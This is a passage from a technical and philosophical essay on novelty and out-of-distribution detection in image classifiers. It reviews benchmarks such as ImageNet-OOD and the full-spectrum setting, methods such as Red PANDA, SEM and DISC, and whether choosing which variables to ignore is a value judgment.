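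guide(v) = Σₖ ⟨v, cₖ⟩ cₖ

ignore(v) = v − Σₖ ⟨v, cₖ⟩ cₖ

The first keeps only the part of v that lies along the chosen directions, and the second removes that part. The detector then compares the transformed features with those of the nearest training images. CLIP needs no further training.

In one test, the training images showed red digits from 0 to 4, and the detector had to find higher digits in any colour. In another, the training images showed waterbirds on water, and the detector had to find landbirds on any background. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

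| Features | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.4 | 82.3 |
| Ignoring colour or background | 97.4 | 84.8 |
| Guided by the digit or the kind of bird | 98.5 | 95.6 |

Guiding worked better than ignoring in both tests. Yun and colleagues consider ignoring harder because it has to remove every irrelevant attribute, and the Waterbirds results support this. Adding training images of waterbirds on land raised the unchanged features' AUROC only to 83.0%, so the background was evidently not the main obstacle. Guiding discards the background along with everything else unrelated to the kind of bird.

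This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' view that naming nuisances is easier. They mean that the operator can more easily know what to write, whereas Yun and colleagues mean that the method has more trouble carrying out the instruction. The results do weaken Cohen and colleagues' claim that an operator typically can't specify what is relevant. When the phrases mentioned only the kinds of bird in the training set, guiding still reached 94.3%. The operator had to know that the anomalies would differ in kind of bird, but not which kinds would turn up. With traffic violations, she would know less in advance about how the anomalies would differ, and guiding a detector by kind of bird would not lead it to flag a waterbird covered in oil.

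Words can also express rules that no collection of images contains. *Cerberus* (2025) describes a video system that learns what is normal from recordings and lets supervisors add rules such as "cycling is allowed only by day". Under this rule, a bicycle in the dark is anomalous, though neither the bicycle nor the darkness is anomalous by itself. A camera on a path without this rule might record exactly the same scenes.

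However, a detector that accepts a description doesn't necessarily use its meaning. Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Words Matter?*, studied medical detectors that compare an image's features with two fixed vectors, made from descriptions of normal and abnormal tissue. Before the comparison, the features pass through an adapter, a small network trained on real or synthetic anomalies. The researchers replaced the two text vectors with random ones and retrained the adapter. As long as the random vectors were as far apart as the originals, the mean gaps in AUROC were only 0.16% to 0.26%.

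They explain this by a symmetry. The score depends on the text only through the difference between the two vectors. The adapter can't compensate for a change in the length of that difference, but it can rotate its features to match any direction. In such a system the operator expresses her purpose through the examples of anomalies, and rewriting the description would change little after retraining. The result does not apply to training-free methods, such as the one by Yun and colleagues, because nothing in them can adjust to a change in the text.

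### What the list leaves out

No operator can think of every nuisance in advance. *OOD-CV* (2021), a benchmark for testing vision models under individual nuisances, had five: the object's shape, pose and texture, the surrounding context, and the weather. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) added a sixth, occlusion, where something hides part of the object. Both lists are limited to factors that people can label with reasonable effort. Both also include shape, since a van and a sports car are both cars despite their different shapes. In the examples with dogs and foxes, however, shape was the relevant feature.

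Red PANDA tolerates gaps in the list fairly well, because anything the operator forgets to name stays in the features. The forgotten nuisance then causes false alarms, and she can add it to the list when they become annoying. Forgetting a relevant attribute when guiding a detector is worse, because the detector then misses an anomaly and nobody may notice. But this advantage is limited, according to the *No Free Lunch* argument, because every nuisance left in the features adds noise, and with enough of them the detector also begins to miss the anomalies the operator wants to find.

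In some recent work, a language model lists the features. In *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the model writes ten short functions from plots of measurements over time, each computing one feature. The researchers' own list of ten features had missed some anomalies because none of those features registered them. People still supplied the purpose, since the model's instructions included examples with and without labelled anomalies.

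### When the nuisance carries information

A complete list of nuisances can also do harm if removing them discards information that the operator needs. Red PANDA assumes that the nuisance never affects whether an input is an anomaly, but a nuisance can satisfy this assumption and still be correlated with an attribute that does affect it.

In the traffic recordings, for example, gender and vehicle are perfectly correlated. The contrastive loss makes the features of women and men cover the same region, so the network may learn to place taxis where it places buses. The reconstruction loss might not prevent this, because the generator receives the driver's gender and can infer the vehicle from it. The features could then no longer distinguish a taxi from a bus. The woman on the bus would no longer cause an alarm, but the system would also miss a taxi parked at a bus stop, because a bus is allowed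 to stand there.

Cohen and colleagues expect their method to perform worse when the groups have little in common, and their results are weakest on Edges2Shoes, where the photographs include no sandals and the sketches include no boots. Yun and colleagues note that guiding can also lose relevant attributes if they are correlated with one another.

Particle physicists face the same difficulty with the mass of a jet. *Robust anomaly detection using NuRD* (2023), a talk abstract, warns that an anomaly detector that depends on this mass can mistake known physics for new physics, and vice versa. Yet Freytsis and colleagues used the combined mass of two jets to search for a new particle, so removing everything related to mass would discard some of the evidence.

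The traffic operator could avoid the problem by adding recordings of women who drive buses and men who drive taxis. The features could then encode the vehicle but not gender. But if she had enough of these recordings, a standard detector would probably also stop flagging the woman driving the bus. Red PANDA is most useful between these extremes, when a few combinations are missing and the rest are common enough to show that gender and vehicle can vary separately.

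## What detectors respond to in experiments

Most post-hoc detectors are not told which variables are nuisances. They compute a score from whatever features the classifier has learned, so only experiments can show whether the score responds more to new classes or to changes in style. These experiments need images in which only the class or only the style changes. William Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD with new classes that look as much as possible like the familiar ones.

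### Building a set of new classes

The ID classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, and the candidates for new classes come from ImageNet-21K. The photographs in both collections were gathered in the same way, so a new class should bring little change in style. Many candidates overlap with ID classes, so the researchers removed every candidate that WordNet lists above or below an ID class, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ID class "ice cream". WordNet is less reliable for living things. For example, it doesn't link "herbivore" to cattle, an ID class, even though the "herbivore" photographs include cattle. The researchers therefore removed everything listed under "organism". They seem to have missed a few entries, because the published list includes nine human occupations, among them nurse and astronaut.

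They also had to consider which distinction a classifier has learned. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, they point out, is also a classifier of animals and vehicles. If the label means "dog", a cat belongs to a new class, but if it means "animal", only the cat's appearance is new. To avoid such cases, the researchers broadened each ID class by finding the common ancestor of each pair of classes in WordNet and moving each class up to the level just below such an ancestor. If dogs and vehicles were the only classes, "dog" would become "living thing", and cats would be left out of the test. The results therefore don't depend on whether a cat counts as new, which the procedure doesn't settle.

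Some classes differ in meaning but hardly differ in photographs. Violas look like violins, and nearly every picture of an aqualung also shows a scuba diver, which is an ID class. Comparing the 5,074 remaining candidates with all 1,000 ID classes would have meant checking more than five million pairs, so the researchers compared only classes with the same direct parent in WordNet, such as microwaves and coffee makers. This left 13,831 pairs. They spent 20 hours choosing classes and six more reviewing images. The finished set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors.

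This care makes the labels more trustworthy but limits the test to clear cases. ImageNet-OOD contains no foxes, violas or unseen breeds of dog, so a high score on it is little evidence that a detector would catch them.

### New objects and familiar objects in new styles

William Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs in per cent for six of the detectors. In the first two columns of results, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the new classes come from either OpenImage-O, which draws on a different photograph collection, or ImageNet-OOD. In the last column, the ID images come from ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes. Max-Cosine measures the angle between an image's features and the classifier's weights for each class, and ASH-B discards most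 of the features before computing a score.

| Detector | Photographs and OpenImage-O | Photographs and ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat MSP by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, both advantages disappeared, and the best of the nine detectors beat MSP by only 0.9 points. The researchers looked at the images on which these detectors and MSP disagreed most. ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, and ASH-B pictures of text. Texture-like pictures were more prominent in OpenImage-O, so at least part of ViM's advantage there probably came from style.

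Every score in the last column is below 50, so the detectors usually ranked a rendition of a known class as more novel than a photograph of a new class. MSP made this error in just over half of pairs, and ViM made it in 64%.

Classifiers mislabel many of the renditions, and flagging a mislabeled image can be useful, so the researchers also looked only at images that the classifier labeled correctly. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then measured the percentage of correctly classified images it also flagged, as shown in the table. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

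| Detector | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 41.9 | 53.6 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 68.8 | 85.3 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 83.1 | 92.3 |

An engineer who used ViM to detect three-quarters of the new objects would also reject over two-thirds of the correctly classified renditions.

A photograph of an ostrich illustrates the problem. At first, MSP and three newer detectors all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, and MSP still ranked it as more familiar than 95.3% of the dataset. The newer detectors' figures fell further, to 83.7% for the energy score, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. One photograph is weak evidence, but the table shows the same pattern.

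The researchers also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights. They expected AUROCs of about 50, since these networks had learned nothing about any class, and found roughly that for ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors flagged blurred images as novel and scored noisy ones as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Some of the response to blur and noise therefore does not depend on training. This is a fault only if novelty is defined relative to what the network has learned. A detector that responds to blur without training might still help someone looking for failing cameras, but one that scores noisy images as more familiar would not.

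### An advantage that comes from misread images

MSP was also the best of the nine at failure detection in every test. With ordinary photographs and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9, compared with 84.1 for the maximum logit. Yet the maximum logit was 0.7 points better at detecting new classes, which also count as errors in failure detection. To explain the reversal, Yang and colleagues divided the ID photographs by whether the classifier got them right.

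| Comparison | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified and new | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Misclassified and new | 54.7 | 61.8 |
| Correctly classified and misclassified | 86.4 | 77.7 |

In each row, the AUROC is the percentage of pairs in which the detector ranks the first kind of image as more familiar. The overall AUROC for new classes is the average of the top two rows, weighted by the classifier's accuracy. With an accuracy of 76%, this gives

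MSP: 0.76 × 86.9 + 0.24 × 54.7 = 79.2

Maximum logit: 0.76 × 86.3 + 0.24 × 61.8 = 80.4

The maximum logit's whole advantage therefore comes from ranking misclassified photographs as more familiar. This is an improvement for a naturalist looking for new species, because a misclassified photograph of a known species is not a discovery, but it is worse for an engineer who wants to stop the classifier's mistakes.

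### The full-spectrum benchmark

Jingkang Yang and colleagues had found even larger failures in 2022 with the full-spectrum benchmark, which adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID test set. In its digits test, the classifier is trained on MNIST, and the ID test images include digits from MNIST, USPS (another handwritten collection) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with and without the USPS and SVHN digits. The novel images come from either notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, or CIFAR-10. SEM is the team's own detector.

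| Detector | notMNIST, MNIST only | notMNIST, all digits | CIFAR-10, MNIST only | CIFAR-10, all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.8 | 32.5 | 98.7 | 52.2 |
| Energy | 99.7 | 25.5 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| MDS | 88.4 | 79.1 | 99.3 | 68.0 |
| SEM | 99.5 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 69.3 |

When all the digits were included, the energy score went from almost perfect to far worse than chance at detecting letters. House numbers make up 57% of the ID images in that version, and a small network trained on MNIST probably misreads many of them. The benchmark counts flagging any ID image as a mistake, but flagging some of these would be useful for catching the network's errors.

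The researchers tested how much style alone could explain by computing a score from the averages and standard deviations of the network's first-layer activations, which mostly reflect properties like contrast and texture. When MNIST was the only ID data, this score had an AUROC above 99.7 on all six sets of novel images. A detector could therefore get an almost perfect score on the usual MNIST test without being able to distinguish between digits.

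SEM uses the style score as a correction:

SEM(x) = log p(last-layer features) − log p(first-layer style)

Subtracting the style term would leave only content if content and style were independent and the last layer recorded both. Subtracting it raised the average AUROC on near novelty only from 87.3 to 88.5, so most of SEM's success there came from the last-layer features. On far novelty, it raised the average from 60.8 to 69.7, but the style score alone reached 72.6.

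The results for chest X-rays are just as uneven. When the ID images came from several hospitals, MSP ranked a CT scan as more novel than a chest X-ray in only 11% of pairs, while SEM did so in 99.5%. But SEM did little better than chance at rejecting CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. Wang and colleagues later tested SEM with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, without covariate-shifted ID images. SEM averaged an AUROC of 73.7 on six standard OOD sets, compared with 93.4 for MSP, and scored below 50 on three tests with held-out classes.

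*OpenOOD v1.5* has since adopted the full-spectrum setting. William Yang and colleagues report that detectors did much worse in this setting than in the traditional one, so the problem extends beyond digits.

### Why IS-OOD points the other way

These results seem to contradict the IS-OOD benchmark, in which most detectors responded strongly to semantic shift and much less to covariate shift. The range of styles explains part of the difference. IS-OOD's real images come from ImageNet-21K, whereas ImageNet-R includes origami, embroidery, tattoos and graffiti. But on IS-OOD's generated images, which cover 51 styles, MSP, KNN and MDS scored stranger styles as more novel.

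The same detector can look sensitive mainly to content or mainly to style, depending on how much each varies in the test collection. Suppose a novelty score equals twice the shift in content plus three times the shift in style. If content shifts by up to 8 units and style by up to 1, content can add up to 16 to the score and style only 3. If the ranges are swapped, content can add up to 2 and style 24.

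Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 67.9 for the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C and 86.7 for the renditions of ImageNet-R. Two sets of new classes fell in between, at 80.3 and 75.1. Whether covariate shift is easier to detect than new classes therefore depends on which shift the researcher chooses.

The image sets also differ in the objects they show in a strange style, which are supposed to be new in IS-OOD but are familiar in ImageNet-R. A strange style may push the classifier's confidence towards a middling value. This would make familiar objects look more novel and new objects less novel, producing both results. IS-OOD includes objects that barely differ from those in training, such as the African bush elephant, as well as very different ones, so it can measure how scores rise with the degree of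 semantic shift. ImageNet-OOD leaves out the borderline cases and counts all its classes as equally new.

The two studies measure distance with different features. Long and colleagues divided CLIP's features into a semantic half and a covariate half. William Yang and colleagues used a single distance, from a network trained without labels on PASS, a photograph collection intended as a replacement for ImageNet. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, and fitted a line to the AUROCs of each set. For the energy score, the line started at an AUROC of about 0.86 for ImageNet-R and about 0.77 for ImageNet-OOD. The lines' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for MSP but not for the energy score.

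The newer detectors reacted more strongly to renditions than to new objects at a similar measured distance. But similar distances need not mean similar amounts of change. The network used to measure distance had learned to give similar features to recoloured and cropped copies of the same image, so it may understate colour changes that a classifier would register.

The AUROCs for ImageNet-R do not depend on any measure of distance, and they are good evidence that a detector can score a familiar object in an artistic style as more novel than a new object. The wider claim that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift requires measuring both shifts in a common unit. Neither study has one, since a level of style in IS-OOD is not equivalent to a level of content.

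### Measuring something other than novelty

Even when the style is unchanged, a detector may miss a new class because its score does not directly measure whether a class is new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this problem affects all detectors built on an ordinary classifier. MSP and the energy score measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, but it may be confident about an image from a new class. MDS and KNN measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, but a new class may have features close to them.

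When a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs, MDS detected them with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had not needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Detectors can also mistake familiar images for new ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have several correct labels, which makes the classifier unsure. Scores based on uncertainty distinguished these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

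The researchers then tested how much advance knowledge of what the novel images looked like could improve a detector. When they kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given OOD set, the AUROC of MDS rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made MDS worse at detecting textures and nature photographs, so an engineer cannot choose the right directions without some idea of which novelty to expect.

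A much larger network trained on internet images reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even a linear classifier trained on features of both ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. The paper calls this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might use the same features to find differences that a linear one misses.

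Some networks did much better on ImageNet-OOD because their earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, which contains the test images. The networks had therefore already seen the test classes, even though those classes were missing from their final list of labels. The result shows that wider training can help, but does not measure how well the networks would detect a class they had never seen.

### Training on outliers

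An engineer who has some idea of what to expect can include examples of it in training. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be as unsure as possible about a set of stand-in outliers:

loss = classification loss on ID images + α · cross-entropy with equal class probabilities on outliers

For a classifier of dogs and cats, the target for an outlier such as a bus is 50% for each class. The factor α, set to 0.5 in the experiment, controls how much the outliers count.

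*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one also trained on outliers. Training on outliers improved detection of most sets of new classes, but not of MNIST, which looks very different from ordinary photographs. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of known classes (corrupted copies and images from two other photograph collections). Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell too. The paper attributes the loss to training the network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of inputs, which may well include familiar objects in unusual styles.

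Outliers from another source often differ from the training data in both content and style, so a network can learn to be unsure about both. SODIUM, which also trains the classifier to ignore changes of style, avoided the loss of accuracy on PACS.

The benefit for detection also depends on which outliers the engineer chooses. Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure with 300,000 random images raised the maximum logit's average AUROC from 94.4 to 98.6 for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The results were much worse on larger images. In the easier of two tests with new bird species, the AUROC fell from 88.3 to 79.2 when the outliers were photographs of scenes, and to 75.2 when they came from YFCC15M, a broad photograph collection. The researchers also found that detection got worse as the distance between the outliers and the test images grew. Much of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore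 seems to come from outliers that happened to resemble the test images.

In the same study, using scene photographs as outliers also lowered the maximum logit's AUROC for ImageNet-R from 86.7 to 80.5. Wang and colleagues count this as a loss because they want the detector to flag changes in style. On the full-spectrum benchmark, flagging fewer paintings of known classes would count as an improvement.

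### Reporting the two kinds of change separately

A detector with two outputs could meet each standard with a separate score. Wang and colleagues propose treating semantic and covariate shift as independent axes. In their model, the shape of a bird's beak might be a semantic attribute and the background a covariate one. A semantic detector should respond when the distribution of semantic attributes differs from the training distribution, and a covariate detector should do the same for covariate attributes. Their example is a self-driving car trained to recognise other cars by day. It needs a semantic alarm when a bicycle appears and a covariate alarm at night, when it may recognise cars less reliably.

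These two alarms would give a different result for each of the four photographs of dogs and foxes. For example, the dog photographed at night would trigger only the covariate alarm.

Wang and colleagues use separate test sets for semantic and covariate shift but apply the same score to both. A low maximum logit could result from a new class or a new style, so their experiments do not yet provide a detector that distinguishes the two.

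They also propose outlier-aware accuracy, which combines the two concerns. It counts an image as a success if the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it correctly, or if the detector rejects it and the classifier would have been wrong. Suppose the system accepts a daylight dog and labels it correctly, accepts a night dog but calls it a cat, rejects a fox, and rejects another night dog that the classifier would have got right. Two of the four outcomes are successes, so the outlier-aware accuracy is 0.5. This is a reasonable measure of failure detection, but it merges the two axes into one score.

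An alarm for covariate shift probably should not rely on the classifier's final output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that engineers design image networks and their training to keep predictions the same when, for example, an object's position changes. The better a network does this, the less one can learn about the change from its predictions.

Earlier layers may keep the missing information. In a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, Wang and colleagues found that images of the other six classes produced much the same early-layer activations as familiar images and differed only in later layers. SVHN's house numbers differed from familiar images in the early layers but resembled them more in later ones. An engineer could use the early layers to measure style and the later ones to measure content. SEM already computes a quantity for style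 and another for content, but subtracts one from the other. Reporting both would be a small change, although the last-layer features still contain some style.

In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) take many measurements of each image instead of one or two. They first tested existing detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using images including flipped images, adversarial attacks, butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors distinguished these images well from ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but the scores for different kinds of novelty overlapped so heavily that neither a clustering method nor a small trained network could reliably identify the kind from the score.

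They also prove that some confusion of this kind is unavoidable. If images with the same score can differ from one another, two different distributions of novel images can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. Suppose a night dog and a daylight fox both score 7. A detector that uses only the scores cannot distinguish a stream with nine night dogs for every fox from one with nine foxes for every night dog.

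The proof also applies when the score is a list of, say, fifty measurements instead of a single number, as long as different images can share the same list. More measurements can make harmful coincidences rarer, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will separate new classes from changes of style.

The team's own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct images by removing noise in many small steps. DISC compares each image with the model's reconstruction at several noise levels, using different measures of similarity. In one example, with a model trained on photographs of butterflies, a measure of structural similarity distinguished flipped and partly blacked-out images from ordinary ones. A measure of perceptual similarity fell more sharply for CIFAR images but stayed fairly stable for the blacked-out ones. A single score would therefore lose information contained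 in the pattern across measures and noise levels.

This may explain why a single score from a diffusion model can perform so badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* scored images by the loss of a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The score detected iNaturalist's nature photographs fairly well but failed on textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them. Jaziri and colleagues report that DISC matches or outperforms leading detectors on images and tabular data and also identifies the type of shift.

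They use "type" to mean a particular corruption or dataset. They chose this finer division because different changes call for different responses. An engineer might remove the noise from one image, discard another and use a third to retrain the classifier. But identifying the type doesn't measure novelty along the two axes, class and style. Handwritten digits differ from CIFAR-10 in both, and a detector can correctly identify an image as a handwritten digit without measuring how much of the novelty comes from each.

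## Whether choosing nuisance variables is a value judgment

Every detector reflects somebody's decisions about what to ignore, such as whether to list snow as a covariate and whether to treat rotated images as the same. Inferring from this that choosing nuisance variables is a value judgment conflates three claims. The first, relativity, is that an input is novel only relative to a representation. The second, underdetermination, is that the training data do not determine which representation to use. The third, value-ladenness, is that choosing a representation involves values.

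The evidence for relativity and underdetermination is strong. Le Lan and Dinh showed that changing the coordinates can change which inputs count as improbable, and Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled images cannot single out one set of underlying factors. The ugly duckling theorem supports both claims. But do relativity and underdetermination imply that choosing nuisance variables is a value judgment?

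Whether choosing nuisance variables is a value judgment depends partly on what counts as a value. Philosophers of science distinguish epistemic values, such as accuracy and reliability, from social, ethical and political ones. An engineer who prefers features that lead to fewer errors is applying an epistemic value. Hardly anyone objects to that, and the dispute is about non-epistemic values.

The relativity of similarity does not by itself make choosing nuisance variables a value judgment. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, discuss the philosopher Nelson Goodman's argument that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respects. Goodman compared similarity to motion, which also requires a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground. Nothing about the passenger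 makes either frame the correct one, but a physicist who picks the ground because it simplifies the calculation has not made an ethical judgment.

Underdetermination alone does not make the choice a value judgment either. *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, a conference abstract, starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm beats all others on every possible problem. It concludes that every principled way of choosing between theories involves non-epistemic values. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions beyond its data. But an assumption such as "similar images usually have the same label" can be true or false regardless of what anyone wants, and an engineer can adopt it because it has worked before.

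Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, also finds some arguments from underdetermination to value-ladenness "too quick", because they leave out the epistemic reasons for designing algorithms one way rather than another. He still accepts the conclusion, because putting those reasons into practice inevitably introduces other values. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives the example of a conflict between data quality and representativeness. A hospital might train a detector only on the cleaner images from its best scanner, or on images from every clinic in the region. If it uses only the cleaner images, most of the false alarms will probably be for patients at clinics with older machines.

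### Inductive risk

The best argument that the choice is a value judgment concerns the consequences of error. Rudner (1953) observed in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

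Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term from Carl Hempel. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take such risks long before they accept a hypothesis, including when they classify their data. Her main example is a study of rats given dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven experts used a new classification system meant to make the categories clearer, but they still disagreed and decided by majority vote.

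A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which can lead to weak regulation and harm to the public. One who calls every borderline growth a cancer will tend to make it look more dangerous than it is, and industry may pay for unnecessary precautions. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its rules.

Douglas gives values only an indirect role here. They can justify demanding more evidence before calling a growth harmless, because a mistake would cause harm, but wanting the growth to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is.

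### A new disease or a new scanner?

A novelty detector takes the same kind of risk. Suppose a hospital starts to receive chest images with a fine grain that was absent from the training data. There is a 5% chance that the grain in a given image signals a new disease, and otherwise it comes from a new scanner. An alarm sends the image to a radiologist. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit, a missed case M units and a correct decision nothing. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are

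alarm: (1 − p) × 1

no alarm: p × M

The alarm is cheaper when pM is greater than 1 − p, or in other words when p is above 1/(1 + M).

| Cost of a miss | Alarm worthwhile above | Expected cost of an alarm at 5% | Expected cost of no alarm at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/101, or about 1% | 0.95 | 5 |
| 5 | 1/6, or about 17% | 0.95 | 0.25 |

The hospital should therefore raise the alarm if the loss from a miss is 100 and stay silent if it is 5. The two options are equally good when the loss is 19.

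People who agree on every fact about the grain can still disagree about the alarm because they disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A figure of 100 might suit a contagious disease that kills without early treatment, and 5 might suit one that usually clears up by itself. False alarms take up the radiologist's time, while a miss harms the patient and perhaps others whom the patient infects. Weighing one against the other is an ethical judgment, even if the hospital makes it by accepting the software's default setting.

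### Why removing a variable is different from setting a threshold

One might object that this calculation only sets a threshold. The image and the 5% are the same in both rows of the table, so an engineer could choose the representation on technical grounds and leave the threshold to the hospital. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* criticises the similar strategy of admitting that values influence the data and the final decisions while overlooking value-laden choices inside the algorithm.

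The strategy fails if the engineer has already removed the grain. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 images have grain, and 10 of those 200 show the new disease, which leaves no other trace. A detector that records the grain can assign those 200 images a 5% probability of the new disease. A detector that is invariant to grain can't distinguish them from the rest, so at best it can assign every image a probability of 0.1% (10/10,000). The table gives the lowest total cost that each detector can achieve.

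| Cost of a miss | Grain recorded | Grain removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Flag the 200 images: 190 | Flag none: 1,000 |
| 5 | Flag none: 50 | Flag none: 50 |

If the loss from a miss is 100, no threshold can fix the second detector, because it can only flag none of the images or all of them, and flagging all of them gives a loss of 9,990. Removing the grain adds no loss only if the loss from a miss is 19 or less. An engineer who removes it therefore makes a choice that suits mild diseases but not dangerous ones, before anyone at the hospital can estimate a probability.

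This decision is also harder to correct. A hospital can change its threshold the next day, but it cannot recover the grain from features that omit it. Reviewing the detector's mistakes may not help if the reviewers look only at those features. *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) calls this a circular validation problem, in which characteristics outside a fixed feature set "can never challenge the representation". *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that the choice of features can deny the people affected the chance to evaluate alternative designs. Douglas notes that inductive risk can arise in choosing categories as well as in applying them.

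Still, not every removal involves an ethical decision. If the chance that the grain signalled a disease were one in a million, a miss would have to be about a million times as bad as a false alarm to justify an alarm. Douglas accepts that there is little point in weighing the consequences of an error that almost certainly won't happen. An engineer who discards the last digit of an image's file number relies on a factual belief that hardly anyone would dispute.

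### Networks that ignore too much

Removing the grain was a deliberate choice, but networks also learn to ignore things that matter without anyone intending it. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a change to an image semantic if it changes the label an "oracle", such as a human judge, would give. They call any other change a nuisance. They looked for semantic changes that had no effect on a network.

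The researchers built a reversible network, which converts an image into a list of numbers and can convert the list back into an image. Only the first 1,000 numbers, one for each ImageNet class, affect the classification. The researchers combined these numbers from one image with all the other numbers from a second image, then converted the new list into an image. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, misclassifying 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images compared with the ResNet-18's 30.4%. The researchers found the same problem in an ordinary ResNet-152, using a search instead of a reversible design.

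A post-hoc detector that used only those probabilities would give both images the same novelty score. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which does not reward a network for using more features once a few predict the label well.

Engineers can make the problem worse by imposing invariance. To protect a classifier against adversarial attacks, they often train it to give the same answer whenever an image changes by less than some fixed amount. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that such classifiers were more likely than undefended ones to overlook changes that altered the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. One of the classifiers was mathematically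 proven to keep giving the original, correct label for 87% of the test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit, and the team asked people to label the results. The classifier's labels matched theirs on only 12% of the edited images. The proof was valid, and the classifier's labels had stayed the same as it guaranteed, but people saw different digits.

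A smaller limit would reduce this problem but not remove it, because turning a 3 into a 5 can take fewer pixel changes than moving the 3 slightly to one side. With a small limit, the classifier may misread the 3 after it moves, and with a large one, it may call the new 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained with larger limits agreed with people less often on edited digits. When edits within a limit of 0.4 changed the label people gave a digit, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, and five defended networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time.

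The trade-off would disappear if the measure of distance always placed two images with the same label closer together than two with different labels. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone with the measure and one labelled example of each digit could label every other image correctly by finding the nearest example. An engineer therefore can't settle which differences are negligible before solving the task.

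These old experiments on classifiers, mostly with very simple images, show that ignoring harmless changes can conflict with noticing important ones, so the engineer has to decide which errors to risk. They do not show that the choice of limit is an ethical one, and misreading a digit in a laboratory harms nobody. But the engineer's decision would affect patients if the digits were doses on a prescription.

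### Which differences between burritos may an agent ignore?

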